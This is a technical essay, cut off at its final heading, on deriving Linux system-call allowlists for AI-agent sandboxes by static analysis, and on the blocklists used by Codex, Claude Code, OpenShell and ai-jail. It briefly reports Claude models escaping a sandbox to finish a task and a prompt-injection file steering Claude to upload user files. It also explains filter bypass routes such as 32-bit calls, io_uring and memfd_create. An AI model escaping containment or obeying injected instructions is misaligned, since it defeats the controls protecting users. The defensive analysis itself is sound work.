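# Deriving system call allowlists for AI-generated code by static analysis, and the excess permissions that remain

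## System calls, filters and the idea of a safe superset

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the machine it runs on. On Linux, a sandbox can include a system call allowlist, which is a fixed list of the requests that the program may make of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel refuses all other requests. People can write these lists by hand, but *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a list tailored to one program requires detailed knowledge of that program and is hard to maintain. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can derive the list automatically. It usually produces a superset, which contains the calls the program could make plus some that it never makes. The size of that surplus and what it lets code do matter more when an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by writing and running code) has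 just written the program and nobody has read it.

### From a function call to the kernel

A program must go through the kernel to reach a disk, a network card or another process. It does this with system calls, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* define as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs use them to read files, get more memory, open network connections and start other programs. Each call has a number. In *sysfilter*, DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues count 347 system calls in Linux 5.5 on x86-64, the 64-bit instruction set of most desktop and server processors.

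Suppose a C program opens a file by calling open(), a function in the C library. The function puts the system call's number into %rax, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots), and the arguments into up to six others: %rdi, %rsi, %rdx, %r10, %r8 and %r9. It then executes the syscall instruction. The processor switches into kernel mode, and the kernel looks the number up in a table and runs the matching handler. The Linux man-pages' *syscall(2)* give the register for the number as eax, which is the lower half of %rax.

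The kernel identifies system calls by number, and the library functions that programmers call by name do not always make the system call of the same name. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, exit() makes the system call exit_group, and fork() makes clone. The function open() made the open system call until glibc 2.26, when it switched to openat. These examples come from the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*. Even a careful reading of source code can therefore produce a wrong list, and a list that fits one build of a program may fail on the next.

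### A filter with four calls

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is the kernel feature that restricts system calls. Its first version, from 2005, permitted only four calls and killed the process if it made any other, according to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*. Pure computation could run within that limit, but almost no real application could. Since 2012, a process has been able to attach its own filter, a short program in the instruction language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was originally used to sort network packets. The kernel runs the filter at every system call, before the call's handler starts.

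A seccomp filter receives only the call number, a code for the architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the six arguments as raw numbers. It cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. A filter can therefore block all file opens, but it cannot allow one file and refuse another, because the argument holds only the address of the file name. If filters could read memory, one thread could present a harmless file name for the check and another could replace it before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* notes that seccomp's design rules out such attacks.

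DeMarinis and colleagues print a filter that permits four calls. In words, its ten instructions are these:

| Step | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Load the architecture code. |
| 2 | If it is x86-64, continue; otherwise go to step 10. |
| 3 | Load the system call number. |
| 4 | If the number lies in the range of the x32 convention, go to step 10. |
| 5 | If the number is 0 (read), go to step 9. |
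| 6 | If the number is 1 (write), go to step 9. |
| 7 | If the number is 15 (rt_sigreturn), go to step 9. |
| 8 | If the number is 60 (exit), go to step 9; otherwise go to step 10. |
| 9 | Allow the call. |
| 10 | Kill the process. |

The caption to the printed filter swaps two labels, giving 15 as exit and 60 as sigreturn. In the kernel's system call table, in TOMOYO Linux's *Linux/arch/x86/entry/syscalls/syscall_64.tbl*, 15 is rt_sigreturn, which resumes normal execution after a signal, and 60 is exit. The mistake doesn't affect what the filter allows, because the filter compares numbers and both are on the list.

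A write passes at step 6. A call to open a network socket (call 41) matches none of the four comparisons and ends at step 10. So does exit_group (call 231), so an ordinary C program under this filter would do its work and then be killed when it tried to exit. Instead of killing the process, a filter can make the call fail with an error number, allow the call and log it, or let a supervising process decide.

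Without the architecture check in steps 1 and 2, an attacker could bypass the filter's intended limits. A 64-bit process on x86-64 can usually still make 32-bit system calls with the instruction int 0x80, and the 32-bit table numbers the calls differently. DeMarinis and colleagues give the example of 102, which is the harmless getuid in the 64-bit table but socketcall, which provides access to networking, in the 32-bit one. The four-call filter allows numbers 15 and 60, which are chmod and umask in the 32-bit table that Chromium's *Linux System Call Table* lists. Without the check, a filter meant to allow little more than reading and writing would therefore let an attacker change file permissions.

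Step 4 deals with x32, a rarer convention that shares its architecture code with ordinary x86-64 but sets an extra high bit in the call number. An allowlist doesn't need this step, because a number with that bit set cannot equal 0, 1, 15 or 60. A blocklist refuses only the calls it names, so without the step a program could set the bit and avoid matching any of them. The Linux man-pages recommend allowlists for this sort of reason, and also because someone has to update a blocklist whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new call.

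### Inheritance, and what lies outside the filter

A child process runs under the same filters as its parent, and the filters stay in place if a process replaces itself with a different program through the call execve. A process can add filters if the existing ones permit the calls needed to do so, but it cannot remove any. When several filters are present, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result. With plain allowlists, a process under lists A₁ and A₂ can therefore make only the calls in A₁ ∩ A₂. An attacker who takes over the process completely is still limited to those calls. The drawback is that any helper program is also limited to the list of the program that started it.

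An unprivileged process must also give up the ability to gain new privileges before it installs a filter. Otherwise it could start a program that runs with administrator rights and use the filter to make that program's attempt to drop those rights fail silently.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, but sandboxing also requires other mechanisms, such as Landlock, namespaces or microVMs. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process limit itself to certain file paths and network ports. Namespaces give a process its own view of things like the file system, the network and the list of running processes. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so the program's system calls go to that kernel instead of the host's.

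### Least privilege in three sets

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An unfiltered Linux process has far more. The kernel offers every such process both execve and listen, the call for accepting network connections, but DeMarinis and colleagues found that about 45% of the C and C++ applications in Debian's development distribution do not use execve and about 65% do not use listen.

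"Its job" is ambiguous, though, and it helps to separate three sets of calls:

- T, the calls that this particular task needs;
- R, the calls that the program can really make, on any input;
- A, the calls that the analysis lists and the filter therefore permits.

An analysis is sound if A contains every call in R (R ⊆ A). If the program can do the task, then T ⊆ R as well, and the excess permissions A \ T (the calls in A but not in T) split into two separate parts: A \ R, which comes from the analysis, and R \ T, which comes from the program doing more than the task needs. Better analysis can shrink A \ R but not R \ T, because the program really can make the calls in R \ T.

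DeMarinis and colleagues describe their target as the "developer-intended" calls, or R. This is reasonable if one trusts the developer. If the code is hostile, R also includes its hostile calls, and a sound analysis will put them on the allowlist.

Three standard scores describe how well A matches R:

precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|A ∩ R| / (|A| + |R|)

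Vertical bars denote the number of calls in a set. Precision is the share of calls on the allowlist that the program can make, and recall is the share of calls the program can make that are on the allowlist. A sound analysis has a recall of 1.

A hypothetical program counts the lines in a log file and has an option to download the file first. Apart from the calls that every program makes at start-up, counting the lines of a local file needs openat, read, write and exit_group, so T has four members. The download option adds socket and connect, so R has six. The analysis also lists execve and chmod because they appear in library code that it could not rule out, so A has eight. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 12/14, or about 0.86. Half of the list is excess for the task, with two calls added by the analysis and two by the unused download option.

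Now suppose a different analysis lists five calls, all of R except connect. Its precision is 1, its recall is 5/6 and its F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91. It has the better score, but its filter kills the program whenever someone uses the download option. F1 treats a needless call and a missing call as the same kind of error, but they are different kinds of error for a filter. The score is hard to interpret unless recall is known. When recall is 1, precision is F1 / (2 − F1).

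Another difficulty with published scores is that R is not available for comparison. Thévenon and colleagues define a false positive as a call that the analysis identifies but the program never invokes at run time. In practice, "never" can only mean "not in the runs that somebody observed". A call that the program makes only under a rare error condition may therefore count as a false positive, which makes the measured precision too low.

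### Why tool builders settle for a superset

No tool can compute R exactly for every program. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P that reads no input and makes no network calls ever finishes. We could add a final line to P that opens a socket, and the socket call would be in R exactly when P reaches that line. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program finishes. Many programs are simple enough for an exact answer, but a tool that has to return a list for every program will sometimes be wrong, and its builder can choose only whether the wrong lists contain too many calls or too few.

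One approach, dynamic analysis, is to run the program on a set of tests, record its system calls with a tracing tool such as strace or with a filter that logs calls instead of blocking them, and permit only those calls. Let D be the recorded set. Every call in D really happened, so D ⊆ R and the list contains no false positives. The problem is R \ D, the calls that no test triggered. The Linux man-pages warn that testing may miss faults caused by a filter when they occur in rarely used parts of a program, such as the code that runs when a disk is full. D also depends on the machine. Some calls, including those that read the clock, normally run without entering the kernel, but on different hardware the same program may fall back to the real system call, which a trace from the first machine would not contain.

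Static analysis instead errs toward allowing too much, because it lists every call it cannot rule out. Thévenon and colleagues justify this by comparing the effects of each error. A missing call makes a filter treat normal behaviour as an attack, which they consider unacceptable in production, while a needless call only makes the filter looser. This ranking suits someone who trusts the software and wants it to keep running. DeMarinis and colleagues explicitly assume that the code is benign and that an attacker hijacks it through a bug. Someone running a throwaway script that they can't assume is benign might well rank the errors differently, since a needless permission could do much more harm than a failed run.

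Soundness is also harder to achieve than to define. DeMarinis and colleagues describe their lists as complete on any input, and report that 411 programs passed about 38,500 tests under the resulting filters. This is good evidence that the filters work in practice, but it proves only that A contained the calls those tests triggered. Thévenon and colleagues say that no existing tool for compiled programs, including their own, can guarantee a complete list.

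## What sandboxes for AI agents filter today

People who run coding agents on Linux often already have a system call filter, and a derived allowlist would be applied in addition to it. If the existing filter permits the set of calls G and the derived list permits the set A, the two together permit only G ∩ A. The gain from deriving a list is therefore G \ A, the calls that the existing filter permits but the derived list refuses.

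Sandboxes for current AI agents allow nearly every system call. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, NVIDIA's OpenShell and the open-source tool ai-jail all use blocklists, which allow any call not listed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

### Codex and Claude Code

Codex is a coding agent that can run shell commands on the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, on Linux it uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default, with network access off. Bubblewrap starts a command inside new namespaces, where the command sees only the files that the caller exposes.

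The seccomp part is mostly a network filter. One version from before April 2026 blocks 17 calls outright. Thirteen are networking calls, such as connect, bind and listen. The others are ptrace, which debuggers use to control another process, and the three calls of io_uring, an interface that lets programs queue input and output operations for the kernel. The filter also limits socket and socketpair to Unix domain sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. It can do this because the first argument of each call is a plain number that identifies the kind of socket. A blocked call fails with the error EPERM ("operation not permitted"), and the program keeps running.

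A change to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) on 28 April 2026 blocked process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev, which read and write another process's memory. In one configuration, Codex sends permitted traffic to a proxy through long-lived helper processes. Before the change, a command running as the same user as a helper might have used these calls to inspect or tamper with its memory.

In the 17-call version, Codex installs the filter only when it restricts the network. Turning on full network access therefore also removes the ban on ptrace, even though ptrace has little to do with networking. When Codex cuts off the network completely, it also runs the command in a separate network namespace, so the filter is a second barrier.

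Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, bubblewrap puts shell commands in a network namespace with no outside connection, and permitted traffic goes through a proxy. The seccomp filter is optional, and the only function Anthropic documents for it is blocking Unix domain sockets.

The Codex filter does almost the reverse, permitting Unix sockets and refusing the other kinds. The optional filter blocks Unix sockets because many of them appear as files, so a network namespace doesn't cut them off, and some connect to powerful services. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket is effectively access to the host. On WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, a command can start Windows programs such as PowerShell over a Unix socket, and blocking this requires the optional filter.

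Neither filter applies if the sandbox doesn't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when a required component such as bubblewrap is missing, but users and administrators can configure it to exit instead.

### OpenShell, ai-jail and Cursor

The system call filter in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox runtime for agents, used to restrict only the types of socket a program could open. In *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (2026), merged on 2 April, the developer johntmyers added six system calls that the filter always blocks and three that it blocks only with certain arguments.

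Two of the nine restrictions close a gap in Landlock, which controls access by file path. A program can use memfd_create to make a file that exists only in memory, then run it with execveat without giving a path. The filter now refuses memfd_create, and execveat with the flag that makes this possible. It refuses ptrace and process_vm_readv to protect other processes in the sandbox, and bpf and io_uring_setup because those parts of the kernel have a long history of vulnerabilities. It also refuses mount, and it refuses unshare when a program uses it to create a user namespace, in which an ordinary process can act as an administrator.

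OpenShell now stops programs from using the seccomp call to install a filter, so a program inside the sandbox can't tighten its own limits that way. Anyone adding a derived allowlist would probably have to build it into OpenShell's start-up code.

The security firm Trail of Bits advises handling equivalent calls the same way, such as seccomp and prctl, which can both install a filter. The April change restricts seccomp but not prctl. It also refuses process_vm_readv but not process_vm_writev, which writes to another process's memory.

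The longest list belongs to ai-jail, which wraps coding agents in bubblewrap and Landlock as well as seccomp. Version 0.9.0 refuses 43 calls on x86-64, or 48 in its stricter lockdown mode, and the developers wrote the threat beside each group:

- Loading a kernel module would let an agent run code inside the kernel and escape every other layer.
- Mounting file systems could expose host files that bubblewrap had hidden. The list covers both the older mount calls and the newer ones that do the same job.
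- Attackers use userfaultfd to pause the kernel at a chosen moment, which makes some bugs much easier to exploit.
- Operations submitted through io_uring don't pass through the filter one by one, so a program could use it to get around a ban on another call.
- Changing the system clock could break the checks on security certificates.

Lockdown mode also blocks calls that can reveal where data sits in physical memory. Normal mode permits them because the Java virtual machine and Go programs may have legitimate uses for them. Even this list blocks adjtimex but permits clock_adjtime, which can adjust the same clock, an omission of the kind that Trail of Bits warns about. The risk is small because changing the clock also requires a privilege that ordinary processes lack.

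The table compares how the three filters treat some of these calls. The Codex column includes the April 2026 additions and applies when the network is off.

| Call | Codex | OpenShell | ai-jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| process_vm_readv | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| io_uring_setup | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| process_vm_writev | Refused | Permitted | Refused |
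| bpf | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| mount | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| memfd_create | Permitted | Refused | Permitted |
| unshare | Permitted | Refused for new user namespaces | Refused |
| connect | Refused | Permitted | Permitted |

The first three calls in the table are the only ones that all three filters block outright. A permitted call can still fail for other reasons. For instance, an ordinary process can't mount a file system unless it first gains the necessary privilege, perhaps through a user namespace.

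Less is known about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* lists Landlock, seccomp and AppArmor (another Linux access control system) as the mechanisms Cursor uses. It also warns that some agent sandboxes silently run commands unprotected when a container doesn't meet their requirements. Cursor's source code is closed, as Agent Safehouse's *Cursor Agent* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the seccomp filter is an allowlist or which calls it refuses.

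### One profile for many programs

ai-jail's developers considered an allowlist but rejected it. They say that agents run arbitrary compilers, language runtimes and other tools, and that nobody can predict which system calls those will need. Codex has the same problem. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that started them.

A sandbox's filter must permit every system call that any of its programs needs, so adding a tool can lengthen the allowlist but never shorten it. Most of the Debian applications that DeMarinis and colleagues examined don't use `listen`, but a shared profile must permit it if even one tool in the session starts a local test server. The calls that the filter can still block are mostly for administration, debugging and rarely used kernel features, and ai-jail's list contains roughly these calls.

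OpenAI has loosened Codex's filter to let more tools run. In August 2025 it permitted recvfrom and some uses of Unix sockets, because cargo clippy, a program that checks Rust code, failed without them. Four months later *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) permitted sendmsg and recvmsg, which can pass open files and connections from one process to another. This change let one of Codex's own tools run in the read-only sandbox. The developers argued that keeping dangerous open files away from the process was a better defence than blocking these calls.

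The error a filter returns can break programs. Recent versions of glibc start threads with clone3 and fall back to the older clone only if the kernel reports that clone3 doesn't exist. A filter that returns "operation not permitted" instead breaks every program with more than one thread, so ai-jail permits clone3 and relies on bubblewrap to contain it. A small sandbox called evalbox uses an allowlist and blocks clone3 entirely, because the flags that would create new namespaces sit in memory, where a filter can't read them. It permits clone after checking the flags, which that call passes as a plain number.

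General-purpose sandboxes have made similar compromises. Docker's default profile is an allowlist, but a very broad one. It is usually said to refuse about 44 of more than 340 calls, though that count is several years old and no longer reliable as an exact figure. Docker refuses calls introduced by new kernels until its maintainers add them to the list, and whether it permits some calls depends on the container's privileges. Trail of Bits notes that Docker blocks io_uring by default. The desktop sandboxes Flatpak and Firejail start from blocklists. Android uses an allowlist for its apps, based largely on the calls its C library makes, so it too has to cover a huge range of programs.

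For the log-counting program from the previous section, the derived list would block most of the about 300 calls that ai-jail's filter permits. The list had eight calls, apart from those that every program makes at start-up. It would still permit execve and chmod, which the analysis included by mistake, and none of the three filters in the table refuses them either. With the network off, Codex's filter refuses connect, so the unused download option would already be harmless.

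An allowlist derived by static analysis can easily permit fewer calls than ai-jail does, but the number of calls is a weaker measure of safety, because ai-jail already blocks many of the calls that its developers considered most dangerous. Most of the 300 it still allows are calls that ordinary programs make.

### Giving the program a different kernel

A filter on a shared kernel leaves the host exposed to bugs in every call it permits. Virtual machines, including microVMs such as Firecracker, instead send the program's calls to a separate kernel, so the host handles calls only from the software that runs the virtual machine. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the sandboxed program's calls, handles most of the work itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host.

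An allowlist's contents matter less to the host when the program runs on a guest kernel or gVisor. If the program exploits a bug in a system call it doesn't need, it compromises the guest kernel or gVisor, and it still needs a second weakness to reach the host. A much tighter allowlist can also protect the host from gVisor, because gVisor is a single known program and its developers can work out in advance which calls it needs. gVisor installs such a list on itself as a seccomp filter, in case the code inside takes it over.

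NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtualization for agents, since they run arbitrary code by design and that code can attack the host's kernel directly. It ranks gVisor above a shared kernel but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's. Virtualization is recommended but not mandatory. The mandatory measures limit network connections, file writes outside the workspace and changes to the agent's configuration files, but do not include a system call list.

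NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with that of calling the language model, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as high for a virtual machine and low for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on Linux. It also says that a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation.

Anthropic has used both approaches and describes some drawbacks unrelated to speed. Code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. This is safer for the user but prevents much of the work a coding agent is meant to do. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's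 main program out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

A separate kernel also doesn't protect whatever the sandbox deliberately shares. In one case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained instructions for Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own web service, which the network rules had to permit, so the virtual machine didn't stop it. Anthropic writes that the virtual machine software, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but that the network proxy it built itself failed. This is one company's account of its own incidents, but it suggests that a stricter system call allowlist would not have prevented the most serious failure it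 describes.

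## Finding the code a program can reach

A tool derives an allowlist from a compiled program by finding which code can run and then which system calls that code makes. The first step largely determines how long the list is. Most Linux programs use the C library, and *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) notes that this library implements almost every system call. A tool that listed every call in a program and its libraries would therefore permit nearly everything, even for a program that prints one line and exits.

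Tools find the code a program can reach by building a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They start from the functions that run first, follow every call, and ignore any code they never reach. Wrongly keeping a function can add an unneeded system call to the allowlist, while wrongly dropping one can leave out a system call the program needs.

The tools sysfilter (DeMarinis et al.), B-Side (Thévenon et al.) and Chestnut (Canella et al.) build this graph in different ways. One version of Chestnut is built into a C compiler, and the other analyzes compiled programs.

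### Loading and disassembling the program

sysfilter starts with the program's main file. A compiled Linux program names the shared libraries it needs, and each library names the ones it needs in turn. sysfilter follows these names until it has every file. One of the files is the dynamic loader, which brings the libraries into memory when the program starts. Its system calls count too, because it runs inside the same process.

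The tool then has to disassemble the program, which means turning its machine code back into instructions. No method can do this correctly for every program, because data can look like instructions and machine code doesn't mark where functions begin and end. DeMarinis and colleagues rely on the fact that GCC and LLVM, the main C compilers on Linux, keep code and data apart and add a table of function boundaries, which programs use for handling exceptions. The table remains even after a developer strips the program, removing the names of its functions and variables. B-Side uses angr, an open-source framework for analysing compiled programs, to do the disassembly, and assumes that the code isn't obfuscated.

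A tool can miss code, and any system calls in it, when these assumptions fail. DeMarinis and colleagues note that Intel's C++ compiler mixes data into code, and that hand-written assembly may lack the table. A tool can also miss code in ordinary libraries. In glibc 2.24, about 30 functions lie entirely inside other functions, and execution can pass from the outer function to the inner one without a call instruction. sysfilter looks for these overlaps and links each pair of functions in its graph.

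Analyzing source code avoids disassembly but has other problems. Chestnut's compiler version doesn't read assembly files, so it misses clone, which its C library implements in assembly. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, found glibc's source hard to follow because it defines some functions several times, gives others aliases and puts system calls inside nested macros. Their tool, sysverify, finds direct calls in the compiled library and uses the source only for calls through pointers.

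### Direct calls

A direct call instruction contains the address of its target, so a tool can read it. sysfilter starts with the program's entry point and the functions that run automatically at start-up and exit, both in the program and in its libraries. It scans them for direct calls, adds the targets, and scans those in turn until it finds nothing new. It also follows jumps from one function into another, because compilers often replace a call at the end of a function with a jump.

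When a program calls a library function, the program's file contains only the function's name, and the loader finds the library that supplies it. sysfilter follows the loader's rules to find the same function. glibc also has several versions of some functions for different processors and picks one at run time. sysfilter keeps all the versions, so the allowlist doesn't depend on which processor runs the program.

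This part of the graph has few errors if the disassembly is correct, but it omits every function that the program calls only through a pointer.

### Calls through pointers

A program can store a function's address in a variable and later call the function through that variable. C programs use such pointers for callbacks, and C++ programs use them for virtual methods. Zhan and colleagues give an example from glibc's code for remote procedure calls, where the call instruction is `callq *(%rax)`. The processor reads an address from the memory that %rax points to and calls the function at that address. Other code stored the address in a structure earlier, so the target can't be identified from the instruction alone.

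Zhan and colleagues attribute many of static analysis's false positives to calls through function pointers. For each such call, the tool has to include every function the pointer might refer to, plus everything those functions can call. In the log-counting example, execve and chmod could have been added to the list through such calls in library code that the program never runs.

In *iResolveX*, Santra, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran BPA, a conservative analysis that tracks the values each block of memory might hold, on 14 programs compiled at four optimisation levels. BPA left an average of 196 possible targets for each pointer call. The compression program bzip2 had only 2, but the web server nginx had between 444 and 527, and optimised builds of a Go-playing program had more than 1,300.

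These averages somewhat overstate the problem for a system call filter. The filter needs only the combined set of reachable functions, so a wrong target adds nothing to the set if the program can reach the same function another way. One badly resolved call can still add many functions if it brings in a large part of a library that nothing else uses.

Points-to analysis is a more exact approach that tries to trace which addresses each pointer can hold, but it is slow on large programs. Canella and colleagues report that an earlier tool by Ghavamnia and colleagues, which used points-to analysis, increased the time to compile nginx from 1 minute to 83 minutes. They report that Chestnut's compiler version added 7.9 seconds and found similar sets of system calls. Zhan and colleagues also avoided points-to analysis, because its running time grows with the cube of the program's size.

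### Address-taken functions and pruning

The simplest of the rules that need less computation assumes that a call through a pointer can reach any address-taken function, meaning any function whose address the program stores somewhere. It considers only these functions because a pointer can lead to a function only after something puts that function's address into it.

sysfilter finds these functions from relocation entries, which tell the loader which stored addresses to adjust. It requires position-independent programs, which can run at any location in memory. DeMarinis and colleagues argue that every absolute function address in such a program must have a relocation entry, so the entries give a complete list. sysfilter adds all the address-taken functions to the graph, along with everything they call directly. This produces a large set, because one stored address can bring in a long chain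 of functions even if the program never uses it.

sysfilter then prunes the set. If the address of a function appears only in unreachable functions, no running code can obtain it, so sysfilter removes the function and anything that only it called. Each removal may make other functions unreachable, so the tool repeats the check until nothing changes.

Addresses stored in data are harder to rule out, because running code might load the address of a whole array of function pointers and then use any entry. To check whether any code uses the array, sysfilter must find where it begins and ends from symbols, the names and sizes that stripping removes. Without symbols, it keeps every function whose address appears in data.

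### An example with eleven functions

DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate the method with a small program containing main, ten other functions, and an array, fp_arr, that holds the addresses of f6 and f7.

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| main | Calls f1, then calls the function whose address f1 returned |
| f1 | Returns the address of f3 |
| f2 | Returns the address of f4 |
| f4 | Calls f5 |
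| f5 | Calls a function from fp_arr |
| f7 | Calls f8 |
| f9 | Runs automatically before main and calls f10 |
| f3, f6, f8, f10 | Make no calls that matter here |

sysfilter begins with main and f9. It adds f1, which main calls, and f10, which f9 calls.

The address-taken functions are f3, f4, f6 and f7. sysfilter adds all four, as well as f5, which f4 calls, and f8, which f7 calls. It leaves out only f2, because nothing calls it or stores its address.

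Pruning first removes f4, because only f2 takes its address and f2 is unreachable. It then removes f5, which only f4 called. In a stripped program, pruning stops here. With symbols, sysfilter can also determine that only f5 used fp_arr, so it removes f6 and f7, and then f8.

| Stage | Functions in the set | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls only | main, f1, f9, f10 | 4 |
| With all address-taken functions | main, f1, f3, f4, f5, f6, f7, f8, f9, f10 | 10 |
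| Pruned, without symbols | main, f1, f3, f6, f7, f8, f9, f10 | 8 |
| Pruned, with symbols | main, f1, f3, f9, f10 | 5 |

The pointer in main always leads to f3, so the last set contains exactly the functions that run. If f8 used execve to start another program, only the stripped version's filter would permit execve, although the two versions behave identically.

Pruning is safe only if the tool has found every place where reachable code takes a function's address. Canella and colleagues tested sysfilter on three statically linked programs, which contain their libraries instead of loading them. Pruning removed main and the rest of the application's code from each program, so sysfilter found only 18 system calls in the media tool FFmpeg, 15 in busybox (a collection of small command-line utilities) and 12 in the database server Redis. When the researchers made it treat every function as reachable,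 it found 53, 152 and 74.

Canella and colleagues didn't establish whether this was a bug or a flaw in the method. The test may also have been outside sysfilter's stated limits, since compilers don't usually make static programs position-independent. DeMarinis and colleagues saw no such failures in their own tests. Still, the result shows how much code an analysis can miss by failing to follow one call. The start-up code normally passes main's address to the C library, which calls main through a pointer.

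### Starting small instead

B-Side starts with too few functions and adds more, the reverse of sysfilter, which prunes an overly large set. Thévenon and colleagues found that most programs take only a few tens of function addresses, but that treating all of them as possible targets still made the call graph much too large. B-Side therefore counts only "active addresses taken", those that reachable code loads.

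B-Side starts at the program's entry point and searches the graph that angr provides. It collects the function addresses that the reachable code loads and treats each as a possible target of every reachable pointer call. These new links may lead to code that loads more addresses, so B-Side repeats the search from the entry point until a pass finds no new addresses.

In the eleven-function example, this rule would find main and f1, then f3, whose address f1 loads. It would never reach f2, so it would not find f4. If f9 were also a starting point, the rule would find the same five functions as sysfilter, without needing symbols.

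Building up from the entry point can also leave out some dead code that pruning keeps. If two unused functions each take the other's address, sysfilter adds both to its graph at the start and removes neither, because each appears to be reachable through the other. B-Side starts from the entry point and never reaches either function, so it leaves both out.

B-Side's weak point is how it recognises a stored address. Thévenon and colleagues describe a search for lea instructions that load the address of code. A program that uses an array like fp_arr may load only the array's own address, which belongs to data. A tool that looked only for function addresses in lea instructions would miss f6 and f7 even if main used the array. Real libraries store pointers this way. According to Canella and colleagues, the C library musl keeps pointers to its functions for reading, writing and seeking in global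 file structures.

B-Side missed no calls in tests on six applications and also passed with musl, so it may handle these structures in a way the description omits. DeMarinis and colleagues criticise an earlier study of Ubuntu programs for overlooking function addresses stored in data.

### Matching function types

Chestnut's compiler version can use function types, which a compiled program no longer contains. In C, a function's type consists of the types of its arguments and return value. Chestnut assumes a call through a pointer can reach any function whose type matches the type at the call. The compiler collects this information as it processes each file, and the linker, which joins the files into one program, builds the full call graph.

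Type matching helps most when a program's functions have varied types. It would help very little in the example, because the pointer call in main takes no arguments and returns nothing, and so do f3 to f10. The rule would keep every function except f2. In a more practical case from Canella and colleagues, the functions read and write have the same type, so if a pointer call could reach one, the analysis includes both.

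Matching by type is sure to find every possible target only in correctly typed programs. C lets a programmer convert a function pointer to another type and call it, and the real target may then fail the match. For glibc, sysverify accepts a function as a target only if some code takes its address and its argument types match those of the call. This gives a shorter list than either rule alone, but it can miss a function if either rule does.

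### How well tools resolve pointer calls in compiled programs

Type information would help with compiled programs too, but stripping removes most of it. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) says the remaining clues, such as which registers hold arguments, can be incomplete or misleading. It also says no earlier method had specifically dealt with pointer calls that the compiler has turned into jumps. sysfilter's rule covers such calls because it keeps the address-taken functions regardless of which instruction uses them.

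angr's own results are a poor basis for a filter. On a set of standard benchmark programs, Santra and colleagues compared its graphs with the pointer calls they observed while the programs ran. The slower of angr's two modes found an average of 31.4% of the observed targets and timed out on the largest program, while the faster mode found 4.2%. B-Side adds its own links for this reason. Chestnut's binary version relies on angr's graph, and Canella and colleagues acknowledge that angr sometimes misses a target and therefore a reachable system call.

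angr is also slow. B-Side failed to finish within three hours on 112 of 326 dynamically linked programs, and across all its timeouts 73% happened while angr was building the graph. A timeout at least produces no list, so nobody can install an incomplete one by mistake. sysfilter took about 30 seconds for a typical program.

Even conservative methods miss some targets. BPA found an average of 98.2% of the targets that Santra and colleagues observed, but only about 70% in optimised builds of memcached, a caching server. Santra and colleagues' own tool, iResolveX, uses machine learning and further analysis to discard unlikely targets. It cuts the average from 196 targets per call to 109, while the share of observed targets it finds falls slightly, to 97.8%. The shorter list is worth the few extra misses for someone studying a program by hand, but a filter based on it could break the program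 by blocking a system call that is reachable only through a discarded target.

*Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports an F1 score of 95.2% for its neural network, NeuCall, compared with 73.1% for BPA. As with F1 scores for lists of system calls, a higher score doesn't by itself make a tool safer for building an allowlist.

Language models can now do some of this work. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 stripped programs and standard analysis tools, and asked them to find the targets of every pointer call. The researchers recorded real targets by running the programs on many generated inputs. They also added some calls whose exact targets they knew, and some decoy functions that no pointer call could reach. An agent passed a program only if it found every recorded target, named no extra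 targets for the calls with known answers, and named no decoys.

Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the programs, at an average cost of about $12 each, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 23%. Yao and colleagues call these scores optimistic because their runs couldn't reveal every real target. An agent could also fail a program by including an unnecessary target, which wouldn't break a filter, so the scores don't measure how many programs would stop working. But even the best agent made a detectable mistake on about one program in five, so its answers can't yet replace a conservative analysis.

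### Start-up code

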